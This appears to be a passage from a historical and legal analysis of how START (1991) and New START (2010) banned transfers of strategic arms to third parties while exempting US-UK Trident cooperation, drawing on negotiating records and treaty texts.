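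Shevardnadze had serious doubts about the American draft. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said it would let the United States transfer to Britain "all kinds of strategic arms" covered by the treaty. A statement meant to explain the sale of Trident II might therefore also have allowed the sale of heavy bombers to the Royal Air Force.

Baker replied that American transfers would stay within the existing pattern of cooperation, which would not be transformed. Shevardnadze wanted his experts to study the draft and suggested that the Americans could make it "more definitive". Baker accepted that the subject was still open.

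How much Baker had promised depended on what the pattern was. The United States could sell nothing but Trident II if the pattern meant selling Britain that missile, but almost any strategic weapon might qualify if it meant helping Britain keep its nuclear force up to date.

Bush and Gorbachev met in Washington less than two weeks later. By then their negotiators had almost finished a joint statement on START, and they agreed to state in it that the treaty would not limit sea-launched cruise missiles, as the Office of the Historian's record of a working-group meeting shows. The argument about Britain continued after the summit, with Burt giving assurances in July and Nazarkin proposing terms in October.

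At the same working-group meeting Viktor Karpov, speaking for the Soviet side, criticised Trident II, saying it was very accurate and comparing it to the MX, a land-based American missile that he considered a first-strike weapon. He had a tactical reason to bring up a submarine missile, because he was resisting American pressure to eliminate land-based missiles with several warheads. The comparison is still relevant to Britain, because Moscow had stopped opposing the sale of Trident II to Britain even though Soviet experts considered the missile especially dangerous.

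The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty* describes two Soviet attempts to narrow the exemption. Soviet negotiators first tried to confine it to the Trident II (D-5) missile and, when that failed, to submarine-launched ballistic missiles. The United States "rejected categorically" any such limit.

| Proposed scope of the exemption | Trident II | A later SLBM | Land-based missiles and heavy bombers |
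|---|---|---|---|
| Trident II only (Soviet) | Exempt | Banned | Banned |
| SLBMs only (Soviet) | Exempt | Exempt | Banned |
| The whole pattern of cooperation (American) | Exempt | Exempt | Not expressly excluded |

An exemption for Trident II alone would have been a serious problem for Britain. Once the missile became obsolete, the United States could not have sold Britain a successor without Soviet consent while the treaty or a similar one was in force. Britain had already seen Polaris and Trident I become obsolete.

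Limiting the exemption to SLBMs would have affected Britain much less, because all its long-range missiles were on submarines. The United States seems to have refused this limit on principle. It had told the Soviet Union that it would accept no START constraints on its cooperation with Britain, and even a limit with no immediate effect would have been such a constraint.

By the start of October 1990 the Soviet side was ready to accept less. In *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks*, Burt told Baker that Nazarkin would prefer a statement by the United States, or by the United States and Britain together. Failing that, the Soviets seemed willing to make their own statement, warning that they would treat any expansion of the cooperation beyond SLBMs as grounds for leaving START. The statement they eventually made in July 1991 was vaguer about what would be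 grounds for leaving.

START already allowed either side to withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. With a warning of this kind, the Soviet Union would only have been saying in advance what it might count as such an event, without prohibiting anything.

Nazarkin had used the same method on a much bigger dispute. In 1986 the Soviet Union was demanding a binding American promise not to leave the ABM Treaty as a condition for START. In *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, Nazarkin recalls advising Shevardnadze to drop that demand and instead declare that Moscow would leave START if Washington violated the ABM Treaty. Shevardnadze adopted this approach at a meeting with Baker in Wyoming in September 1989, and the talks could move forward even though the sides still disagreed about missile defence.

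### How much British Trident mattered in Moscow

Nazarkin's chapter is a useful check on the American records because he led the Soviet delegation from April 1989. His list of what he considers the most substantial issues in the talks includes missile defence, heavy and mobile land-based missiles, bombers, cruise missiles and verification, but not British Trident. In his opinion the biggest Soviet concession was the rule that counted all the gravity bombs and short-range missiles on a bomber as one warhead.

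The omission from Nazarkin's memoir is weak evidence, because he was writing decades later and had room for only some of the disputes, but what he told the Americans at the time supports the same conclusion. Shortly before a meeting of the foreign ministers in April 1990, he telephoned Burt to describe the Soviet priorities. Air-launched cruise missiles were "item #1", and he warned that without a deal on them the Soviet military might try to reopen other parts of the treaty. Burt reported to Baker that Nazarkin had included non-circumvention among the subjects on which the Soviets were ready to reach agreement.

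Nazarkin had good reason to worry about the military. On 30 March, days earlier, he had attended a meeting of the Politburo's commission on arms control. The participants were supposed to discuss how to count the weapons on bombers, but instead debated whether the Soviet Union needed START at all. Oleg Baklanov, the Communist Party secretary responsible for defence, then wrote to Gorbachev that the treaty would harm Soviet security. Gorbachev overruled him, and the following year Baklanov took part in the attempted coup against Gorbachev.

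These quarrels help explain why the Soviets could give way on Britain but still wanted something in writing. Other disputes mattered more to them, and it would have made little sense to lose the treaty over four submarines. But someone like Baklanov could easily have attacked an exemption with no limits, and a formal Soviet warning probably made the exemption easier to defend at home.

The Soviets also used the issue for bargaining. In October 1990 Nazarkin told Burt that progress on non-circumvention and other matters would make it easier to settle a dispute over non-nuclear cruise missiles with several warheads. The Soviets would then accept a letter from Baker promising that the United States would not use such weapons to get round the ban on nuclear ones.

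### Hurd's "minimum" force

Britain stayed out of the negotiations, and its ministers consistently said it had nothing to negotiate. This was sensible, because asking for an exemption, as Kennet suggested, would have implied that START could apply to British missiles without one.

Britain gave some reassurance about the size of its force. Douglas Hurd, who became foreign secretary in October 1989, said it would remain "a minimum one in no way comparable" to the American and Soviet forces. The United States endorsed his words in a sentence of its closing statement of July 1991, which the Office of the Historian prints in full. According to the American commentary, the negotiators added that sentence in response to Soviet concern that START would leave out British forces while still allowing unrestricted American support for modernising them.

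Hurd gave no number of submarines, missiles or warheads. The planned British force would have had at most about a tenth of the missile warheads allowed to each superpower, so it easily met his description, though a considerably larger force might have met it too.

The Americans demanded much more precision when they were the ones seeking assurances. The Soviet Backfire bomber was also outside START's limits, and the United States feared that the Soviet Union could convert it to reach American territory. In May 1990 Burt asked for a promise not to convert the bomber and for a limit of 400 aircraft, which he described as a form of non-circumvention assurance. He argued that without a numerical limit the Soviets could build 5,000 Backfires and quickly refit them.

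Moscow eventually promised not to give the Backfire bomber an intercontinental capability, and to keep no more than 300 in its air force and 200 in its navy. The promise was politically rather than legally binding, but it gave Washington two figures to check. Moscow got no such figures for Britain, only the word "minimum".

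## What the 1991 text forbids and what it exempts

START dealt with transfers to other countries in two short passages, one in its main text and one in an annex. Neither mentions Britain or Trident, which appear instead in statements that the American and Soviet governments exchanged alongside the treaty. The two governments' versions differ slightly.

### The ban and its exception

Article XVI, in the State Department's text of the *START Treaty*, bars each side from taking on "international obligations or undertakings" that would conflict with the treaty. The two sides must consult if anything about this is ambiguous. The article exempts "any patterns of cooperation, including obligations, in the area of strategic offensive arms" that existed between a party and a third State when the treaty was signed.

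The ban on transfers is not in Article XVI itself but in the First Agreed Statement, part of an annex that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. In that statement, the two sides agree not to transfer to third States any arms "subject to the limitations of the Treaty". They then repeat the exception and apply it to both the ban and Article XVI.

The two provisions apply at different moments. Suppose the United States had signed a contract in 1995 to sell Trident II missiles to Italy, with delivery in 1998. Signing the contract would have broken Article XVI by committing the United States to a transfer that START banned, and delivering the missiles would have broken the First Agreed Statement. An informal assurance to the Italian prime minister would also have broken Article XVI, at least on the American view. The official commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article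 Analysis of the Treaty Text* interprets "obligations or undertakings" as covering informal arrangements between governments as well as written agreements.

Strictly speaking, the exception in Article XVI was unnecessary. The First Agreed Statement had already exempted sales to Britain from the ban, so a promise to make them did not conflict with the treaty. But the commentary describes the first two sentences of Article XVI as redundant too, because customary law and another article already imposed the same requirements, and it identifies the exception as the significant part. The drafting is odd, but it gave Washington protection for Britain in both the main text and the annex.

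The 1979 SALT II treaty included a general promise not to circumvent its limits but did not ban transfers. START's two provisions expressly ban transfers and contain no such promise. Moscow had obtained the kind of ban it proposed in 1975, but Britain, the country it had most reason to worry about, was exempt.

### What the United States could not hand over

START does not define "strategic offensive arms". The negotiators instead listed the weapons they wanted to limit and wrote rules for each, and these rules determined what the transfer ban covered.

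An SLBM became subject to the treaty when it first left the factory. The ceiling of 4,900 warheads applied only to deployed missiles, but START also restricted where each side could keep its spares, so spares were "subject to the limitations" as well. The United States therefore could not have given France a Trident II from the depot at Kings Bay, even though that missile did not count toward the American warhead total. In 1988 Lord Kennet had asked about missiles that American industry would build for Britain. Under the factory rule, these probably counted as American until the United States handed them over, and it needed the exception to transfer them.

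Removing a missile's warheads did not exempt it from the ban. According to the Federation of American Scientists' commentary, a "warhead" in START was a unit for counting rather than a physical object, and a missile with a non-nuclear warhead was still an SLBM. Exempting missiles without warheads would have made the ban almost useless, because the United States had always sold Britain its missiles without them.

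A side could not avoid the ban by calling a missile a space rocket. Once a side had tested or deployed a ballistic missile to deliver weapons, START treated every missile of that type as a weapon. Moscow therefore could not have sold an ally an old land-based missile as a satellite launcher.

The ban was much weaker on parts and knowledge. For a missile stored in stages, the first stage counted as the whole missile, so a seller could not avoid the ban by shipping the stages separately. But the First Agreed Statement does not mention components, drawings or technical help. Its wording would have allowed the United States to sell an ally a guidance unit or send engineers to advise on a missile the ally was designing. The Soviet draft of 1975 would have banned both.

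How START applied to new weapons was also uncertain. The two sides understood that it would cover a new kind of nuclear weapon comparable to those it already limited. They disagreed about future non-nuclear weapons, which the United States considered outside the treaty. Either side could raise a new weapon in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the forum that START created for disputes, but neither could use the commission to veto its deployment. If the United States had offered an ally a new long-range non-nuclear glider, the two sides could have argued indefinitely over whether the transfer ban applied.

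### Which texts were legally binding

START gave its agreed statements the same force as its articles. Article XVII makes the annexes integral parts of the treaty, and the State Department's *Letter of Submittal* (1991), which sent the treaty to the president that November, lists the Annex on Agreed Statements among them. The annex therefore needed the Senate's approval along with the articles.

The transfer ban was as hard to change as the 4,900 ceiling. Changing either required an amendment that both countries would have had to ratify. The commission could adjust technical details in START's protocols without an amendment, but it could not adjust the agreed statements this way. The negotiators allowed a few provisions, such as the permitted number of space launch facilities, to be changed by simple agreement, but none of those listed in the American commentary concerns transfers.

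Other documents had various kinds of lesser status.

| Kind of text | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Articles and agreed statements | Article XVI, First Agreed Statement | Legally binding parts of the treaty |
| Letters worded as agreements | Yearly minimum for removing Soviet heavy missile launchers | Legally binding, separate from the treaty |
| Joint statements | Meaning of "ton" | Agreed interpretations, outside the treaty |
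| Reciprocal statements | American and Soviet statements on Britain | Positions on the record |
| Political declarations | Soviet limits on the Backfire bomber | Politically binding only |

If one side broke a legal promise, the other could invoke international law. A government could abandon a political promise without legal penalty, according to the commentary on the statements that the Federation of American Scientists hosts, and the other side could respond only politically.

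Negotiators were careful about this distinction when they thought it mattered. On 30 July 1991 Nazarkin gave "formal assurances" in a letter that the Soviet Union would remove at least 22 launchers of its heaviest missiles each year. It was unclear whether those words created a legal duty, so the Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, sent a second letter confirming that they did, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Letters Signed by U.S. and Soviet Representatives* (1991) shows. Neither government sent a similar letter about Britain.

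American sources disagree about how much the statements on Britain settled. The official commentary places them among statements "documenting agreed understandings" and treats these as equivalent to joint statements. But the delegation's telegram, published by the Office of the Historian, lists them as "reciprocal statements" and reports that the ambassadors put all the texts on the record "as reflecting the positions of the sides". The same list includes a pair in which the two governments disagreed about the design of the SS-N-23, a Soviet submarine missile.

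The telegram is the better guide to what happened at the talks, since the delegation wrote it at the time, while the commentary had to present the treaty to the Senate. An exchange of statements showed that each side knew the other's position, but did not show that they agreed. Lawyers could still use the statements to interpret "pattern of cooperation", which the treaty left undefined.

### The three closing statements

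The delegations exchanged their statements on Britain in Geneva on 29 July 1991, two days before the presidents signed the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Statements* (1991) has both texts and a further Soviet declaration dated 31 July.

The United States declared that it had no existing patterns of cooperation involving the transfer of arms limited by the treaty "except with the United Kingdom". By this it meant that it had for many years "helped maintain and modernize" the British deterrent. It said this pattern "currently includes" the agreement to sell Britain Trident II.

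This wording gave the United States a lot of flexibility. "Includes" implies that the pattern already contained more than the Trident II sale, and "currently" implies that its contents could change. "Modernize" made replacing old weapons part of the pattern from the start. But the United States also limited itself by naming Britain as the only case, since it could hardly claim later that an old arrangement with another ally qualified.

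The Soviet reply took note of the American statement but paraphrased it inaccurately. It said that, according to the United States, the pattern "currently consists of" providing Trident II missiles to Britain, which would mean that the pattern contained nothing else. The American statement said only that the pattern includes providing these missiles, which leaves room for other forms of cooperation.

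The change was probably deliberate, since the two sides had negotiated these texts and Soviet negotiators had tried and failed over the previous year to limit the exception to Trident II. The paraphrase let Moscow state a narrower version of the exception without reopening the dispute. But it did not narrow the exception very far, because the Soviet text kept the word "currently", which leaves open that the pattern may later consist of a different missile.

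After quoting the Soviet reply, the American commentary concludes that both parties understood the pattern to mean maintaining an independent deterrent, not any specific weapon system or category of arms. That was certainly the American understanding, but it is hard to infer that the Soviets shared it from their reply, which names only one weapon.

The Soviet Union also warned in its reply that if the United States changed the pattern in a way that circumvented START's "terms and purposes" and shifted the strategic balance, it would consider its supreme interests jeopardised and claim the right to withdraw.

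The Soviet test had two parts, and a change in the pattern had to meet both. If the United States had sold Britain two heavy bombers, Moscow might have called this circumvention, but two aircraft would not have altered the balance between the superpowers. A very large sale of Trident II missiles might have altered the balance, but it would still have been the kind of transfer the pattern had always included.

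In practice the test restrained the Soviet Union very little. Each side remained the judge of its own supreme interests, and Article XVII required only that it give six months' notice and describe the events behind its decision. The Soviet Union could even have withdrawn over Britain on grounds it had not listed in 1991. But if it had left START because Britain ordered one more submarine, it would have had trouble explaining how the order met its own published test.

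In its own statement on Britain, the United States did not contest the Soviet warning, although it had contested a similar one a few weeks earlier. On 13 June 1991 the Soviet Union declared that an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty would be grounds for leaving START. American negotiators answered that such claims had no legal or military foundation. The official commentary only repeats the Soviet position on Britain. Washington may have found the warning about Britain easier to tolerate because it depended on changes that the United States had already assured Moscow it did not intend.

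In its one-sentence declaration of 31 July, the Soviet Union confirmed that it had no existing commitments or patterns of cooperation that included transferring the arms limited by the treaty. The negotiators had accidentally left the declaration out of the final meeting, and the Soviet foreign ministry delivered it in September, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the commentary.

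The exception was neutral in form, covering any pattern between "a Party and a third State". But its cut-off date excluded the Soviet Union, which had no such pattern when it signed and could not create a qualifying one afterwards. The declaration only made it very hard for Moscow to claim later that an existing arrangement had been overlooked. The American commentary traces the exclusion to Article XVI, but the First Agreed Statement is the more direct obstacle because it bans the transfers themselves.

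### Did the exception freeze the relationship in 1991?

The treaty left open whether the exception covered only what the United States was supplying or had promised to Britain in July 1991, or the relationship as it later developed. The first reading would limit the exception to Trident II and its support, while the second would keep it in force even if the weapons changed.

The best textual argument for the frozen reading is the phrase "existing at the time of signature". Negotiators who wanted to exempt all future cooperation with Britain had no obvious need for a date. Elsewhere in START, "existing" refers to a closed list. Article III names every type of missile that existed on the day of signature, including Trident II, and applies different rules to new types. If an existing type of missile lost that status when it became a new type, perhaps an existing pattern of cooperation would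 also lose its status if it became a new one.

Article V also supports a narrow reading of the exception. It allows each superpower to modernise and replace its own strategic offensive arms except where the treaty prohibits this, but START has no matching sentence about a third State's forces. A lawyer for Moscow could also have argued that an exception that could grow without limit would defeat the purpose of the ban, which the two sides had agreed "in the interest of the viability and effectiveness of the Treaty".

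The argument for the evolving reading starts from the word "patterns". The negotiators chose a word for repeated conduct instead of exempting existing contracts, sales or missiles. By adding "including obligations", they implied that a pattern was wider than any legal commitment within it. By 1991 the United States had supplied Britain with Polaris, agreed to sell it Trident I and then replaced that offer with Trident II, so the pattern at signature was to replace old missiles with newer ones.

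On this reading, the date still matters because it determines which relationships qualify. Britain's did, but one that the United States began with France in 1992 would not have.

Two other exceptions in the same annex also support the evolving reading. START required missile storage sites to be at least 100 kilometres from the areas where mobile missiles operated, but two existing Soviet sites were closer. The Fourteenth Agreed Statement names both sites, lowers their minimum distance to 20 kilometres, and bars the Soviet Union from re-establishing them after eliminating them. The Fifteenth does much the same for a training centre at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, and also limits it to 12 mobile launchers.

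The negotiators knew how to write an exception that would not grow. They named the site, set a limit and provided for its end, but did none of this for Britain. The list of existing missile types in Article III also implies that they could have limited the British exception, because a similar list for Britain would have needed only one entry.

The negotiating record also supports the evolving reading. The United States had refused to limit the exception to Trident II, and the Soviet Union signed anyway. Both governments used the word "currently". The Soviet Union warned that it might withdraw if the pattern changed, but did not claim that a change would break the treaty. If the exception had frozen the relationship, Moscow could have made that simpler complaint. This last point is suggestive rather than decisive, since a government can threaten to leave a treaty over conduct that it also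 considers illegal.

This record calls for caution. The fullest explanation of the exception comes from the American government, which was writing for senators and wanted to assure them that START would not affect Britain. The Soviet side is much thinner. Other official descriptions do not settle the matter. The White House, for example, promised in a fact sheet that START would "not interfere with existing patterns of cooperation", which fits either reading.

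The American record also places some limits on the exception. In May 1990 Baker had told Shevardnadze that the pattern of cooperation with Britain would not be transformed. In its closing statement the United States defined the purpose of that pattern as maintaining and modernising Britain's independent deterrent, and endorsed the British promise to keep the deterrent a minimum one. The most defensible reading is therefore that the United States could replace the weapons it supplied to Britain with different ones, but could not use the exception for another country or another purpose. It would also have had difficulty using the exception to help Britain build a force well beyond a minimum deterrent.

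The two governments would have had to settle any dispute themselves. By its terms, the exception removed the pattern of cooperation with Britain from all of Article XVI, apparently including the duty to consult. Article XV still let either side call a meeting of the commission about any question of compliance, but the commission consisted of the two parties, so it could not act unless both agreed.

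### Five test cases

The choice between the two readings affects some transfers and makes no difference to others.

| Transfer | Frozen reading | Evolving reading |
|---|---|---|
| More Trident II missiles for Britain | Allowed | Allowed |
| A successor missile for Britain | Banned | Allowed |
| Heavy bombers for Britain | Banned | Disputable |
| Trident II for France | Banned | Banned |
| Soviet long-range missiles for an ally | Banned | Banned |

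More Trident II missiles for Britain would have been the easiest transfer to justify under the exception, particularly if they replaced missiles the Royal Navy had fired in tests. Neither the treaty nor the closing statements set a maximum number. A very strict reading that freezes the exception as of July 1991 might cover only the quantity Washington had promised by then, but the two sides never wrote that quantity into the texts they exchanged.

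Suppose instead that Britain had doubled its planned fleet to eight submarines:

8 submarines × 16 missiles × 8 attributed warheads = 1,024 warheads

This equals 21% of the 4,900 ceiling. The exception's wording would still have covered the transfers, but they would have been hard to reconcile with the promise of a minimum force. Moscow could plausibly have argued that they met both parts of its test for withdrawal. Its remedy would have been to leave START, because the treaty gave it no clear basis to demand that the sale stop.

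The choice of reading matters most for a successor missile. If the frozen reading is right, the United States could have supported Trident II for as long as the missile lasted but could not have sold Britain a new one, so the definition of a new missile would have become important. Under the Federation of American Scientists' text of the Twenty-fifth Agreed Statement, a missile whose dimensions differed by more than 3%, but by less than the thresholds for a new type, was only a variant. There would therefore have been a good case for treating a refurbished Trident II with modern electronics and the same dimensions as the missile that the exception already covered.

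Under the evolving reading, Britain could have bought an entirely new missile. The record supports this, because Soviet negotiators had asked for a limit that would have prevented such a purchase and the United States had refused. The question was not urgent in 1991, because Trident II was new and START would run for 15 years. American negotiators had chosen that term partly because they thought they could not foresee political and technological change over 20 years. The question would matter much more if a later treaty repeated the clause.

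It is less clear whether the exception would have allowed the United States to transfer heavy bombers to Britain, but the wording gives the American case some support. The exception covers patterns of cooperation "in the area of strategic offensive arms", a category that includes bombers, and Soviet negotiators tried and failed to limit it to submarine missiles. If the existing pattern meant maintaining Britain's deterrent by any means, American bombers for the Royal Air Force could have qualified.

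But the cooperation since Nassau had centred on submarine missiles. Selling Britain a new fleet of long-range bombers would have looked much more like the transformation Baker had ruled out than replacing Trident II would. The Soviet Union did not agree to such a sale merely by failing to obtain an express ban on it. The American argument for bombers is respectable, but weaker than the one for a successor missile.

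If the exception depends on purpose, it also has a strange result for bombers, because a conventional bomber would have had a weaker claim to it than one equipped for nuclear weapons. START limited both kinds of heavy bomber, and each side could have no more than 75 conventional, training and former heavy bombers combined. Selling Britain a conventional bomber would therefore have been a transfer of a limited weapon, but the aircraft would have done nothing for the British nuclear deterrent.

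The ban clearly covered selling Trident to France, a nuclear-armed American ally, because the United States had declared that it had no qualifying pattern of cooperation with any country except Britain. A contract would have broken Article XVI, and a delivery would have broken the First Agreed Statement. Washington could have made the sale lawfully only by amending the treaty, with Soviet consent, or leaving it.

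One possible way around the ban was for Britain to pass American missiles on to France, which START could not forbid because Britain was not a party to it. If the United States had sold Britain missiles knowing that they would end up in French submarines, the Soviet Union could have argued that the Americans were really supplying France and that the British exception did not cover the sale. The argument seems sound, but the First Agreed Statement does not mention resale, so the Soviet Union would have needed evidence of what the United States knew and intended.

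The Soviet Union could not have given long-range missiles to an ally on either reading. To justify sending such missiles to Cuba, it could have cited its decades of military support for the Cuban government, but it had declared that none of its existing arrangements involved transferring the arms that START limited. START still allowed it to export short-range missiles, because the treaty generally covered weapons of intercontinental range.

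### The ban on basing abroad

The First Agreed Statement alone would have let Moscow put strategic missiles in Cuba as long as Soviet crews kept control of them, but Article V banned basing them abroad. The Eighth Agreed Statement required each side to keep such missiles at permanent bases that it had listed under the treaty.

A side that temporarily stationed bombers abroad had to inform the other if the deployment lasted more than 30 days. If it had more than 30 bombers abroad at once, it had to give notice within 48 hours.

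The exception for patterns of cooperation covered the transfer ban and Article XVI, but not Article V, so the United States could sell Trident II missiles to Britain but could not permanently base its own there. The American submarines that had operated from Holy Loch for almost 30 years therefore needed a separate settlement.

The two governments resolved the matter in letters they had negotiated in late 1990. The American commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Certain Correspondence Related to the Treaty* describes them as a political commitment without legal force. Baker promised to end the operations at Holy Loch and not to set up anything similar. The United States gave up little, because its Navy was moving to larger submarines that did not need a support ship stationed abroad, and it had already decided to leave Holy Loch. The Soviet Union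 confirmed that it had no such site and promised not to create one.

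## Notifying transfers and renewing the exemption, 1991 to 2011

START allowed the United States to keep supplying missiles to Britain, but it had to notify Moscow whenever it sent a Trident II to Britain or took one back. New START renewed the exemption in 2010 and added serial numbers to the notices. In February 2011, a British newspaper reported this as a betrayal of Britain.

### What a transfer notice contained

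START's *Protocol on Notifications* lists the messages that each side had to send the other. Paragraph 8 of its first section covers transfers to or from a third State under a pattern of cooperation that existed when the treaty was signed. The side making the transfer had to report it within 48 hours of completing it and give the number and type of items, the date and the place. Offices called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers sent and received the messages.

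Only the United States could have such a transfer to report, because only its cooperation with Britain qualified for the exception. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications* interprets "items" as the things listed in the Memorandum of Understanding, START's data annex. That list included a complete Trident II but not drawings or engineering advice, so the United States could give Britain a great deal of help without notifying Moscow.

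Moscow received notice of transfers to Britain only after the handover, so it had no chance to object in advance. START required advance notice of some other events. For example, a side that wanted to lower the number of warheads attributed to its missiles at a base had to announce it at least 30 days ahead.

The notice also left out serial numbers. START required "unique identifiers" only for missiles built for mobile land-based launchers, presumably because those are the easiest to move unseen. Moscow would learn that Britain had received, say, 16 Trident IIs on a certain day, but not which 16. The notice did not have to name the submarine that took them or give the number of warheads they would carry.

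The rule was as useful for keeping the American count credible as for monitoring Britain. Every six months each side sent the other complete figures for its missiles, launchers and bombers. If the number of spare missiles at Kings Bay had dropped by 16 without explanation, Moscow might have suspected that the United States had hidden the missiles. The transfer notice explained the drop. It also replaced the ordinary notice of a change in data, due within five days, because START required only one notice for each event.

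### One missile's journey through the count

The protocol does not define when a transfer takes place. For a shared missile pool, the natural reading is that it happens when a British submarine loads or returns a missile. If the sale itself were the transfer, the two navies would have to track which spares at Kings Bay were British, which the pool is meant to avoid.

On that reading, the rules imply the following journey for a single Trident II.

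| Event | American spare missiles | What Moscow learns |
|---|---|---|
| The missile arrives at Kings Bay from the factory | +1 | Notice of the move, within 48 hours of arrival |
| A British submarine loads it | −1 | Notice of a transfer to a third State, within 48 hours |
| The British submarine returns it for servicing | +1 | Notice of a transfer from a third State, within 48 hours |
| An American submarine loads it | −1 | Notice of a change in data, within five days |

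The missile was an American spare while it was at Kings Bay. The United States had to declare it, but it did not count toward any limit, so the United States could enlarge the pool to meet British needs without giving up any of its own missiles.

The American figures excluded the missile once a British submarine had loaded it, and they never included the warheads that Britain put on it. When the missile came back, it became an American spare again, which the depot could service and issue to either navy.

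A missile that Britain fired in a test would never come back, so the only notice would be of its transfer to Britain. Moscow could still work out how many missiles Britain held by subtracting returns and test launches from the number transferred. For example, if the notices showed 60 missiles going to Britain and 20 returning, and Britain had fired five in tests, it would still hold 35. Test launches of long-range missiles are hard to hide, so Moscow could probably have counted them itself.

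The American reports gave the Russians a fair idea of how many Trident missiles Britain held from the 1990s onwards. The accuracy of that estimate depended on the reports, because Russian inspectors could check declared figures at American submarine bases but could not board a British submarine. The Russians also learned nothing from the reports about British warheads, which Britain made itself and could distribute among its missiles as it liked.

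### The Russian case against repeating the ban

On 29 October 2009, American and Russian negotiators met at the U.S. Mission in Geneva to discuss the text of a successor to START, which was due to expire on 5 December. A secret American cable describing the meeting, U.S. Mission Geneva's *START Follow-On Negotiations, Geneva (SFO-GVA-VI)* (2009), later leaked and was published by a website that archives such cables. The cable gives the Russian arguments only as American diplomats recorded them.

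The American draft put the bans on transfers and on conflicting obligations in one article, then numbered XIV. A Russian negotiator, Koshelev, asked how strongly the Americans felt about the ban on transfers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, already forbade both countries to transfer them, so he considered the ban redundant. He said Russia would accept it if the United States wanted it.

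Koshelev also said that the phrase about transfers was not in START and that his delegation found its origin hard to understand. Ambassador Ries, who led the American side, told him it came from the First Agreed Statement, the annex provision that contained the 1991 ban. His mistake is understandable, because the ban does not appear in START's main articles.

Ries replied that the new article was not redundant because it reached further than the NPT. The cable does not record her explaining how, but Koshelev gave an example himself. He had heard the same argument from Ukrainian colleagues, whose country had strategic offensive arms but no nuclear weapons. Ukraine had inherited missiles and bombers from the Soviet Union and given up the warheads.

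The example undermines Koshelev's argument, because the NPT forbids the transfer of nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosive devices, and a missile without a warhead is neither. Britain is an even better example than Ukraine, since the United States had been selling it missiles without warheads since the 1960s and the NPT had never prevented the sales. Without a separate ban, either side could have sold an ally an intercontinental missile and left the ally to supply the warhead.

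Ries also made a weaker argument, that the sentence on transfers was still relevant because it had an important exception, which still existed. Taken literally, this is backwards, because if the treaty had not banned transfers, the United States would not have needed an exception to sell Trident to Britain.

There were better reasons to keep both the ban and the exception. Russia had no pattern of cooperation of its own, so the ban restrained Russia without affecting the main American supply relationship. The exception also gave Washington a written acknowledgement of that relationship. If the new treaty had not mentioned transfers, Moscow could have argued that supplying Britain defeated the treaty's purpose, much as it might have argued about SALT II. Ries argued more cautiously that a prohibition important enough for START deserved restating even if nobody had broken it.

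In 2009 the United States wanted the ban on transfers and Russia thought it unnecessary. This reversed their positions in 1975, when the Soviet Union had proposed a ban and the United States had wanted to delete it. The United States probably changed its position because the exception had removed most of the ban's disadvantages for the Americans.

### How "third States" became "third parties"

Koshelev then asked in return that the ban cover transfers to "third Parties" instead of "third States", because a party could also be an international organisation such as the United Nations. He added that the broader term would make clear that Russia would never transfer strategic arms to Osama bin Laden. Ries called these examples somewhat far-fetched.

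Kuznetsov, a retired admiral on the Russian side, gave the more serious reason for wanting to broaden the ban, which was that international organisations have armed forces too. He pointed out that NATO had armed forces drawn from its members and that American nuclear weapons protected them. Russia had similar obligations under its own collective security treaty. He asked whether the United States intended to transfer nuclear weapons to NATO.

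The NPT already barred the nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever". The Russian wording would also cover missiles and bombers without warheads. The concern about recipients other than states had some basis. In the 1960s the United States had proposed a NATO fleet that would carry Polaris missiles and have crews from several countries. The fleet was never created, but a ban that mentioned only states might not have covered missiles for it.

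Ries explained that the American draft used "States" because of the cooperation with Britain. Her colleague Dean saw that the Russian change would extend the ban to every kind of recipient, while the exception at the end of the article would still cover only cooperation with a third State. Neither side could then use an existing arrangement with an organisation to justify a transfer. Dean said the United States needed to study this in light of its current practices.

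Koshelev agreed that the change would not affect existing patterns and said the article was meant to protect them from disruption. Kuznetsov added that Russia did not object to the cooperation between the United States and Britain. When Ries asked whether Russia wanted to declare a pattern of its own, Koshelev said it had none. By the end, the choice between the two words was the only substantive issue left open in the article.

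Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. Article XIII of the final text, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, bars transfers "to third parties", using the Russian side's word. It exempts patterns of cooperation "between a Party and a third State", using the American side's word.

The mismatch makes a difference in a few cases. The United States would have broken the ban by selling Trident II to NATO as an organisation, even if every missile had ended up on a British submarine. The exception did cover sales to the British government, although Britain had long assigned its submarines to NATO's defence. It would not have covered a company buying a missile for itself, but it would probably have covered a British company that handled missiles for the Royal Navy, because the cooperation would still have been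 between the two governments.

The United States gave up very little by accepting Russia's wording. It kept the one exception it needed, and Ries had told the Russians that it did not make a practice of transferring strategic arms to organisations.

### Article XIII beside the 1991 text

Article XIII has four sentences. The first bars each side from taking on obligations that conflict with the treaty, and the second bans transfers. The third requires the two sides to consult about anything ambiguous in a new body called the Bilateral Consultative Commission, and the fourth contains the exception.

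| | START (1991) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the transfer ban | Annex of agreed statements | Main text |
| Barred recipients | Third States | Third parties |
| Exempt cooperation | With a third State | With a third State |
| Date on which it had to exist | 31 July 1991 | 8 April 2010 |
| Formal statements about Britain | American and Soviet | None attached |
| Serial numbers in transfer notices | No | Yes |
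| Notice of withdrawal | Six months | Three months |

The move into the main text made the ban more visible but did little to change its force, since START's agreed statements were binding too. The new date matters more, because if the exception covered only the relationship with Britain as it stood at signature, New START's version covered it as it stood in April 2010, including anything the two countries had added since 1991. Even on this reading, the least favourable to Britain, its cooperation with the United States could therefore grow from one treaty to the next, provided that it grew during a gap between treaties or on some other legal basis.

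It remained unclear whether the exception also removed the duty to consult. The last sentence of Article XIII begins with "This provision", which could refer to the ban alone or to the whole article. As under START, the doubt had little practical effect, because either side could still raise any issue in the commission.

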